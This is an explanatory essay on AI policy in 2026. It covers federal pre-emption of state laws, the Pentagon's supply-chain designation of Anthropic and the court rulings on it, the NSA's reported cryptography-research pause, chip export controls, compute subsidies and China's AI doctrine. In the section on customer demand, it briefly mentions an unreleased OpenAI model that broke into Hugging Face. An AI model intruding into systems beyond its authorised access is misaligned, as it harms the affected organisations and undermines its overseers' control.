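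The administration argues that such laws would slow American companies down by creating 50 different sets of rules. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump signed the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which presents American leadership in AI as a source of national and economic security. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), the order established a group in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the administration needs judges or Congress to act. The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

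The argument about 50 sets of rules is stronger against laws like Colorado's than against SB 53. Colorado regulates how organisations use AI in decisions about people, which affects many businesses that don't build AI. SB 53 applies to a handful of very large developers, most of which already had safety frameworks. It also imposes no waiting period before release, so it seems unlikely to reduce the country's lead much. A state law requiring months of testing could reduce that lead more, because a company would probably have to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere.

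There is also a reasonable case for federal rules. The NSA can test cyber capabilities with classified information that California doesn't have, and the federal government is responsible for defending the whole country. But it would be a problem if Congress removed the state rules without replacing them.

The two main proposals differ in how they would pre-empt state AI laws. The National Policy Framework for AI (White House, 2026) would pre-empt them and create no new regulator. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, would pre-empt certain state laws only temporarily and set federal rules for transparency, risk assessment and security testing. The draft is closer to a bargain in which developers get one set of rules and the public still gets some protection. That bargain could fail if pre-emption began immediately but agencies needed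 two years to write the federal rules, because neither the pre-empted state laws nor the federal rules would apply in the meantime.

Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026, and SB 53 remains in force. Amodei's legislative plan of 30 November would let the federal government block models, a power the June order withholds, and would still let states go further in most areas. The administration wants voluntary federal testing and fewer state rules.

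## When companies and security agencies disagree: military use and restricted research

The Trump administration let AI companies decide whether to submit their models for testing, but it would not let them decide how the military used those models. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop two limits on the use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. In December *The New York Times* reported a different kind of conflict, in which the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their research on cryptography.

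### From a principle to a working limit

A company that objects to some military uses can prohibit them in its usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do with a model. A contract with a particular customer can loosen that policy or add conditions. The company can also build technical safeguards by training the model to refuse certain requests or by running filters that detect and stop banned activity. Anthropic does all of this, and its Claude Gov models for national security agencies have different safeguards from its civilian models.

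A company can withdraw service from a customer that breaks a contract, but it must first discover the breach, which is hard when the model runs on a classified network. A technical safeguard doesn't require the company to detect a breach. However, it may also block work that the contract allows, such as summarising a report on enemy weapons, and an unexpected refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Military officials therefore have more reason to fear a safeguard than a contract clause.

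If the two sides can't agree, either can end the relationship. The government can also use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel companies to put its orders first, and procurement law to exclude a supplier it considers a security risk. Officials threatened to use the act against Anthropic before excluding the company under procurement law.

### How OpenAI, Meta and Google relaxed their rules

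Anthropic's refusal stood out because three of its largest competitors had recently loosened their own limits.

| | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" uses | No using the service to harm people, for example to "develop or use weapons" |
| Meta, November 2024 | No "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | The same public rule, with an exception for US agencies and their contractors |
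| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Human oversight and due diligence, in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

OpenAI's old policy barred almost any work for the armed forces. The new one let them use its models for tasks such as cybersecurity. OpenAI said that it wanted a clearer rule and that some national security work fitted its mission. Heidy Khlaaf, now at the AI Now Institute, told *The Intercept* that the old policy had been clear, whereas the new one emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to help Anduril, a weapons maker, improve its defences against drones. Some employees objected internally, and OpenAI replied that the work was defensive.

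Meta's Nick Clegg argued that the United States would benefit if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world's standard. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older Llama model, although Meta's licence forbade military use. Meta had no practical way to stop them once they had the weights. Its ban mainly restrained customers who respect licences, including the American military. That was a good reason for Meta to change its rule, but it doesn't apply to companies that keep control of their models.

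In 2018, after staff protests over Project Maven, Google pledged not to pursue weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly ...". In May 2024, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees asked the company to end its contracts with military organisations. When Google later dropped the pledge, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that democracies should lead. Human Rights Watch responded that the decision showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for law.

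An employee could tell whether Google had broken the old pledge by comparing it with a contract to supply a weapon. Under the new wording, the employee would have to show that Google's oversight was inadequate or that a customer had violated international law, probably without access to the facts. Google's explanation also resembles a competitor clause, but it has no triggering event and no minimum standard that would still apply afterwards.

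### What the Defense Department demanded

Metz (2026) reports in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* that Anthropic was the only company providing AI for the Pentagon's classified systems when the dispute began. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

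Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its timeline on a later court opinion. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Amodei defended the limit on autonomous weapons because he considered today's models too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person involved, and he offered to work with the department to make them more reliable. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

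A fairly accurate model might still be unsafe in a weapon. Suppose a system classifies 99% of people correctly in an area with 1,000 civilians and 10 fighters. It will wrongly pick out about 10 civilians and correctly pick out about 10 fighters, so roughly half of its targets will be civilians. A person who checked each target might catch many of these mistakes.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. He made the designation formal on 3 March. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days (by 2 September). CGTN (2026) reported that the government had never before publicly given an American company this designation.

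### Two laws and two court rulings

The department had relied on two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts.

| | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal supply-chain law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
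| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | Late August: found the designation unlawful | 25 September: upheld it by two votes to one |

Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* points out that the California judge's March order still left the department free to use other suppliers. In August the judge went further and ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its views. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products.

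The government's behaviour weakened its case because, in the judge's view, nobody who truly feared sabotage would have acted this way. Officials had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Just after taking action against the company, the department told it that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work.

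The Washington court gave much more weight to the needs of the military. In April it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the department obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

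The laws' different wording probably helps explain the different results. It is hard to call Anthropic an adversary, but any supplier is a "person". It is harder to say whether openly insisting on limits is anything like sabotage. Anthropic argued in its October petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's wording suggests it had other threats in mind.

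The department continues to treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk. After the California ruling, Under Secretary Emil Michael insisted that the designation still applied to the department and the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The Washington ruling then strengthened his legal position. The full appeals court had apparently not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

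Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic throughout. Amodei signed the White House accord on AI safety four days after his company lost in Washington.

### What rivals accepted, and the price of refusing

xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. Its contract allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. On weapons, the wording OpenAI published applied only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. OpenAI kept control of its technical safeguards and ran the models on its own cloud systems, which it considered better protection than a clause in a contract.

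Critics thought the contract's wording on surveillance was too weak, and within days OpenAI amended it to prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Sam Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked opportunistic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the deal.

This episode partly supports both sides of the argument about whether one company's restraint achieves anything. The department quickly found another supplier, so Anthropic's refusal didn't deprive it of frontier AI. But the public dispute drew attention to OpenAI's terms and may have helped produce the stricter wording. Oddly, the department accepted written limits from OpenAI on the same two subjects over which it punished Anthropic, perhaps because OpenAI mostly tied its limits to existing law and policy, while Anthropic wanted limits that would hold whatever the law allowed.

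The designation also raised the cost of refusing. Suppose a supplier earns $50 million a year from the department and $1 billion from businesses that also do military work. If the department only stops buying, the supplier loses $50 million a year. If a supply-chain label also drives away a fifth of the revenue from those businesses, it loses $250 million. Anthropic could survive such a loss, but a smaller company might have to give in. Industry associations supported Anthropic in the *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), probably in part because their members could face the same treatment.

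### Whether the government or the supplier should decide

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, welcomed the April ruling by saying that control of the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Good arguments support this view. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. Commanders also need to know what their equipment will do, which would be difficult if every supplier attached its own conditions. And a rival's armed forces may use AI without such limits, so restrictions on one side could affect who wins a war.

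The argument is weaker when it equates "lawful" with "democratically approved". The officials who want to use a model are usually the first to judge whether the use is lawful, and courts rarely review classified uses. Much of American policy on autonomous weapons comes from a department directive, which the department can change without a vote in Congress. Congress has also never specifically decided whether the government should use AI to analyse bulk data about Americans. If Congress set limits, an elected body would have made the decision, and companies would have less reason to set their own.

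The simplest argument for letting suppliers refuse is the one Anthropic's lawyer gave the appeals court: if the model doesn't meet the government's needs, the government can just not buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). A supplier may also know more than its customer about when a new model fails. Amodei's objection on autonomous weapons was partly a technical warning about the product, which a careful customer would want to hear. The surveillance limit is different, because a more accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective and, for Anthropic, more objectionable.

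A company's right to refuse military work is harder to defend when the government has no other supplier. If one of five frontier companies refuses, the military can buy from the other four, but if all five adopt the same limit, they have in effect made defence policy. People who want industry-wide limits on military use therefore face a stronger democratic objection the more they succeed. Governments can protect themselves by using several suppliers. A national security directive issued in June told defence and intelligence agencies to do so, according to Defense One (2026).

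Much of this disagreement disappears if the government decides what it will do and each company decides what it will sell. The department could have ended its contract with Anthropic, and the California ruling would still allow that. The remaining dispute is over whether the government may also discourage others from using the company's products. The government's case would be strong if Anthropic could secretly interfere with military systems, but weak if the only problem was a limit both sides knew about when they signed.

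### The NSA and research on encryption

In the autumn of 2026, the government was concerned about what AI companies were discovering. Encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to create but very hard to solve. In the RSA system, for example, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers, and an eavesdropper would have to work out the primes from the result. A better way of solving one of these problems weakens every product that relies on it. Engineers then have to replace the encryption method itself, because an ordinary software patch can't fix the weakness.

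Companies and governments were already moving to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist future quantum computers. In July, Anthropic openly published two attacks that its Mythos model had helped find (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because people were still choosing the new standards.

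Later discoveries were more sensitive. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum methods, after AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses in current cryptography. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also backed a faster move.

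*The New York Times* reported the next day that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, some weeks earlier, to pause their cryptography research. The agency reportedly wanted any further work done by a small team that coordinated closely with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that officials feared Chinese theft. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency has since disputed reports that it requested a pause.

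On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that the companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They judged that these posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods, but did not announce a pause. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

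The public did not learn which standards were affected or how badly. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the alarming speculation that resulted, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Some people also confused the secret findings with Anthropic's published papers on lattices, mathematical structures used in many post-quantum methods.

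Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued the day before the joint statement that governments should distinguish between being careful about disclosing a discovery and slowing discovery itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports giving defenders time before researchers publish a dangerous result. But Goldwasser doesn't think anyone can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories, and she points out that people trust an encryption method because it has survived many attempts to break it. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though many cryptographers without such an interest share her view that open attacks make encryption stronger.

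Whether a pause would help depends on how long defenders need, when a rival would make the same discovery, and how likely theft is. Suppose defenders need 18 months after a warning to replace a weak method, and a foreign laboratory will find the weakness in 24 months. If an American laboratory finds it today and warns the defenders, they finish six months before the foreign laboratory finds it. If the American laboratory pauses for nine months first, they finish three months after.

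Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a foreign spy steals the discovery as soon as the American laboratory makes it, which leaves everyone exposed for 18 months. Continuing the research then results in 5.4 months of exposure on average. Pausing results in 7.5 months if the laboratory is no more secure afterwards, but only about 3.8 months if it uses the time to cut the chance of theft to 5%. In this example, a pause is worthwhile only if it makes the laboratory much more secure.

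Goldwasser's argument is strongest for weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Once a laboratory has found one and warned the government, more work on it could help show which systems to replace first, but could also produce a usable attack that someone could steal. Pausing that work would therefore harm defenders less than the general pause on cryptography research that the NSA reportedly requested.

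The NSA's role is another reason for caution. The agency also spies on other countries, so it can benefit from a weakness that only it knows about. If all the research went through a team working closely with the NSA, outsiders would have to trust the agency to report every weakness and not keep some for its own use. Its public call for a faster move to new encryption is evidence that it put defence first this time, because the move will eventually stop American spies as well as foreign ones from exploiting the weaknesses.

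## Chip export controls, subsidies and public contracts

The Defense Department tried to loosen Anthropic's limits by threatening its business. Governments could apply similar pressure to make AI safer by attaching conditions to export licences, land, power, public money and contracts. So far the US government has mostly used such conditions for other purposes, such as protecting the American supply of chips or keeping chatbots politically neutral.

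### How a chip licence works

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. A company that wants to sell a listed chip there needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. For the best chips, officials apply a "presumption of denial", meaning they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under the milder "case-by-case review", an applicant that meets the conditions has a real chance of approval.

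In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* recounts. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The applicant has to show that:

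- the exports will not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity away from them;
- shipments of the chip to China and Macau will total no more than half of its shipments to American customers;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips, to confirm that they are no more powerful than the application states;
- the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, so that banned organisations can't use the chips remotely.

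Chinese companies had already ordered more than 2 million H200s, worth over $54 billion, according to Reuters' *US Approves Nvidia H200 GPU Sales to China with Conditions* (2026). To fill all those orders, Nvidia would need to have shipped 4 million to American customers. Trump also imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026). Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, and those bound for China must now enter the United States for testing first, so the duty probably gives the US government a share of the sales.

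None of these conditions concerns how the buyer develops AI. A Chinese company could meet all of them and then train a dangerous model without safety tests. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, defended the sales, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported that he had pressed his staff to approve them faster.

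### Subsidiaries, smugglers and rented chips

A Chinese developer that can't buy a chip at home may be able to get it through a foreign subsidiary. On 31 May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply any customer whose parent company is based in China, wherever the customer is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's newest chips without licences for 18 months before the confirmation, though Trump officials disputed whether the gap had existed.

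Other chips are smuggled into China. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that since 2024 American officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The investigation is part of a wider inquiry into foreign companies that may have diverted chips to China.

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could also rent chips in a foreign data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that provides "significant volumes" of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires a licence for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion.

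*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. The most powerful chips eligible under the January rule have just under 21,000 units each, so a data centre could rent out about 570 of them before it needed a licence. Frontier developers use far more than that. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

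The same rule formally repealed President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government had never enforced. The repeal also removed an export classification for model weights, so the bureau dropped a planned control on AI models while tightening its controls on chips.

### Whether a compute lead buys time for safety

Supporters of export controls argue that a large lead in compute gives the United States time to make AI safe. If controls halve a Chinese laboratory's research compute, and research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Avi Parrack's estimates suggest, the laboratory makes about eight and a half months of progress in a year instead of twelve. American developers could then give up about three and a half months a year for safety work without the Chinese laboratory gaining on them.

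But export controls don't require anyone to use the time that way. An American company in a close race with other American companies has good reason to use it to get further ahead. The argument would be stronger if the government combined controls on China with a rule at home, such as the waiting period that Dario Amodei proposes.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises figures from the chip research firm of that name, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China despite the controls. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million chips, or half as many as Chinese companies ordered under the January rule. Controls that some buyers evade can still slow a country down. If China would have bought 3 million chips legally but smuggles in 1 million instead, it has two thirds fewer.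 SemiAnalysis has also counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule, which suggests that renting chips through the cloud had been an important way around the controls.

Another objection is that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking by guaranteeing local manufacturers a market. The evidence from January is mixed. The orders for 2 million H200s suggest that Chinese companies did not think local chips were good enough. But on the day the bureau announced its new policy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that David Sacks had said China was "rejecting" the H200. If he was right, the Chinese government was willing to give up computing power in the short term to build its own industry, and selling it more American chips may not change its mind. Controls would then hold China back only until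 its factories caught up, and neither the orders nor Sacks's remark shows how long that will take.

Controls may also make the race more hostile. In Armstrong's two-team model, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity. If controls widened the lead from 0.25 to 0.35 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.7, the leader would take the same precautions as before.

Safety conditions are easier to enforce when chips are rented than when they are sold, because a cloud company can cut off a customer that refuses to let outsiders test its models, while nobody can recall a chip that is already in China. The November rule creates a licensing system that could include such conditions, but the bureau describes the rule's purpose as stopping Chinese companies from training advanced models, not making those models safer. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may respond by training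 at home, where American conditions would not apply.

### When cheap compute makes AI safer

Export controls make compute more expensive for Chinese developers, while subsidies make it cheaper for American ones. It isn't obvious which is safer, because a developer can use extra compute either for safety or for a more capable model. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this choice in a model where competing developers buy compute and divide it between the two. If a developer uses an amount X of compute for performance and Y for safety, then

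performance p = B·X^β

safety s = A·Y^α / p^θ

A and B measure how productive each kind of spending is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with compute. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Safety (s) is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

Suppose compute becomes cheaper and a developer doubles both X and Y. Its safety is then multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). Jensen and colleagues set α and β to 0.5 in their main illustration. With those values and a starting chance of 90%, the results are:

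| θ | Odds of avoiding disaster multiplied by | New chance of avoiding disaster | Safety compute needed to keep the chance at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 91.5% | 1.4 times as much |
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 2 times as much |
| 2 | 0.71 | 86.4% | 4 times as much |

Cheaper compute therefore raises safety when θ is below 1 and lowers it when θ is above 1. The general boundary is α/β. The table applies when developers keep dividing their compute in the same way. In the full model, they can change both how much they buy and how they divide it, and Jensen and colleagues find the same boundary for identical developers. They checked this numerically for many sets of values but did not prove it.

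Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues mention evidence from 2022 that helpful and harmless chatbots improve similarly with size, which is mildly encouraging. But it is weak evidence about today's agents, which can break into computer systems. If each gain in capability makes such agents much harder to control, θ could be well above 1.

Subsidising compute for only one developer has different effects. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. This is a mathematical version of the argument that a lead in compute gives a developer more time. But a smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, and the result may not hold if the developer wants a more capable model for its own sake. American companies clearly do, since better models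 bring in more revenue. Subsidising all of them would also leave them racing each other.

Subsidising the most careful company is not always wise. If only the company that wins the AI race can cause a disaster, helping a developer usually reduces the risk when it takes safety much more seriously than its rivals, but often increases the risk when it is only slightly more careful, partly because the rivals may cut corners to keep up.

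A government could avoid relying on these uncertain effects by offering cheap compute only to developers that commit to a certain level of safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying such contracts. But a developer could use the same chips for safety research or to train a more powerful model, so someone would have to check how the developer used them.

### What governments ask for in return for land, power and money

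The Biden administration made a limited attempt to attach safety conditions to infrastructure. Its January 2025 executive order offered developers federal land for data centres if they used clean power, met security standards and had the models developed there evaluated for national security risks. Trump revoked the order in July and sped up permits for data centres instead.

The AI Now Institute argues that talk of a race with China gets companies this kind of support without obligations in return. It notes that even the Biden administration set few conditions, and that Trump has since rolled them back. It also says that OpenAI threatened to move its business abroad if the US government did not support it enough.

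Europe is spending public money for similar reasons. The European Commission has announced a €20 billion programme for "gigafactories" with 100,000 AI chips each, and France announced around €110 billion in investment pledges at its 2025 AI summit. The institute does not mention any safety conditions on this support. Such conditions would matter less in Europe because the EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers whether or not they receive public money.

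The institute is largely right about American infrastructure policy, but the claim that companies get public support without any duties is overstated. California's SB 53 applies to large developers regardless of who pays for their data centres. The federal government has also asked for something in return for its help, including a preference for American suppliers, though its requests have rarely concerned safety.

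*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) recommends attaching basic safety and security conditions to approvals for AI infrastructure. Suppose, as an invented example, that faster approval lets a company open a data centre six months early, which is worth $1 billion. The company would accept a safety condition that cost it $300 million, because it would still gain $700 million. But if another country offered a speed-up worth $800 million with no conditions, the company would do better to build there. Countries competing for data centres can therefore push each other to weaken safety conditions, much as competing laboratories can push each other to lower safeguards.

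A condition on a data centre's approval has to be worded to last as long as the site does, because the government can't withhold approval once the centre is running. It should also cover everything the developer does, since a condition on one site would only encourage the developer to train its riskiest model somewhere else.

### Where customers want safety and where they don't

Governments need to set fewer conditions if customers already demand safe products. CNAS interviewed dozens of people in industry, government and civil society and concluded that businesses and government agencies are more likely than consumers to demand safety because they tend to avoid risk.

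Even cautious businesses mostly protect themselves. A bank will want to know whether a model might leak its customers' data, but it has little reason to pay for safeguards that stop someone else from using the same model to design a weapon. Strong commercial demand for safety can therefore still fail to cover the risks that most worry security officials.

Companies also use AI internally, which CNAS considers especially hard for governments to monitor. No customer can object or leave over this use. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, which supports this concern. CNAS wants companies to tell the government about certain severe risks from internal use, and suggests insurance and clearer liability to make unsafe products more expensive.

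The number of suppliers also matters. If one supplier became too important to fail, the government might not dare to enforce its conditions. If there were many, the government would find it harder to control access to powerful models or get them all to follow the same safety practices. CNAS does not say which market structure is better for security.

### Federal purchasing rules

CNAS also wants governments to use their own purchases to reward safe AI. A letter from the Department of Energy (2026) notes that in April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets spending rules for federal agencies, replaced Biden's rules on using and buying AI with two new memos. The changes were smaller than the administration's rhetoric suggested. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) covers purchases, and the National Law Review summarises the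 companion memo on use.

| Subject | What agencies must do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Involve privacy officials early and put privacy terms in contracts | Survived |
| Civil rights and liberties | Consider and reduce risks throughout a purchase | Survived |
| High-impact AI, such as systems that decide who gets benefits | Provide human oversight and a way to appeal, and stop uses that fall short | Survived in a revised form |
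| American products | Buy as much American AI as the law allows | Given much more emphasis |
| Political neutrality | Require language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral | New in December 2025 |

Most of the surviving requirements protect people from unfair or careless decisions by the government. They do little about catastrophic misuse or loss of control, which depend more on how a company develops its models than on how an agency uses them.

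The neutrality requirement comes from OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Suppliers of language models must provide an acceptable use policy, user guidance, a way to report biased answers, and a document describing the model, which often includes its known risks and test results. Agencies can ask for more, including whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's regulations. If a supplier breaks the neutrality terms and refuses to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract.

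This is a stronger sanction than anything in the White House accord on AI safety. It shows that the government is willing to make a contract depend on how a model behaves, though the behaviour it has chosen to punish is political bias. An agency concerned about other risks could still use the memo, which lets it consider the suppliers' documents when comparing bids if it announces this in advance. The agency could then choose between two otherwise equal bids based on which developer had tested its model more thoroughly.

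The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, has turned these policies into a standard contract clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia criticised a draft, partly because it might have excluded open-source AI. The agency made some of the changes industry groups wanted, and the clause took effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

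Neither OMB memo binds agencies when they buy AI for national security systems, although the December memo encourages them to follow it where practicable. The December memo also refers agencies to other policies for those systems, including the directive on autonomous weapons, which the Defense Department can rewrite by itself.

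## How China, the European Union and other governments join safety with growth

The US government has rarely asked AI companies for more safety in return for chips, permits or contracts. Several other governments have put safety and growth into the same law or national plan, and most of them say the two aims support each other. The rules companies must obey, the severity of the penalties, and what officials did when a rule became inconvenient help show which aim comes first in practice.

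### China's doctrine of development and security

Chinese leaders speak of "coordinating development and security". In *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026), Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, calls this a major principle of Communist Party rule. The Party has also made it one of the principles for its 2026–2030 five-year plan. The reasoning is that sustained economic growth and national security depend on each other, so officials should pursue both at once.

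Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. It covers accidents and deliberate attacks, and officials also use it for the security of the Communist Party's rule. When an English translation mentions "AI safety", the original may therefore be about a model that escapes its developer's control, a stolen database or a rumour that embarrasses the leadership.

*Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) is a plan by China's cabinet, the State Council, to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. Its target is for the adoption rate of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan does not define this rate, so officials have some freedom in how they measure it. It promises public funding, government purchases and tolerance for failed experiments. Security is the last of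 its eight supporting measures and consists largely of assessment, monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

These are targets for using AI, and they don't depend on China having the world's most capable model. A four-week delay to one new model would pose little threat to a goal of 90% adoption by 2030, because people can adopt the previous model in the meantime. An accident that makes people stop trusting AI agents would be a greater threat.

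### Control and speed

Channing Lee argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) that Americans misunderstand China by looking for their own debate there. Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US organisation that wants America to stay ahead in technology. Americans argue about safety and speed, meaning how fast companies should improve frontier models given how well people can test and secure them. Lee thinks the main tension in China is between control and speed. Officials want AI to spread quickly without weakening the Party's command of information, data and social order.

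Parts of China's government differ over whether to favour control of AI or speed. The Ministry of State Security, which handles foreign spying and political security at home, leans towards control. So does the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and runs the security assessments for AI services. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning body that coordinates the AI+ plan, lean towards speed. Local officials have their own reasons to build data centres and show that people are using AI.

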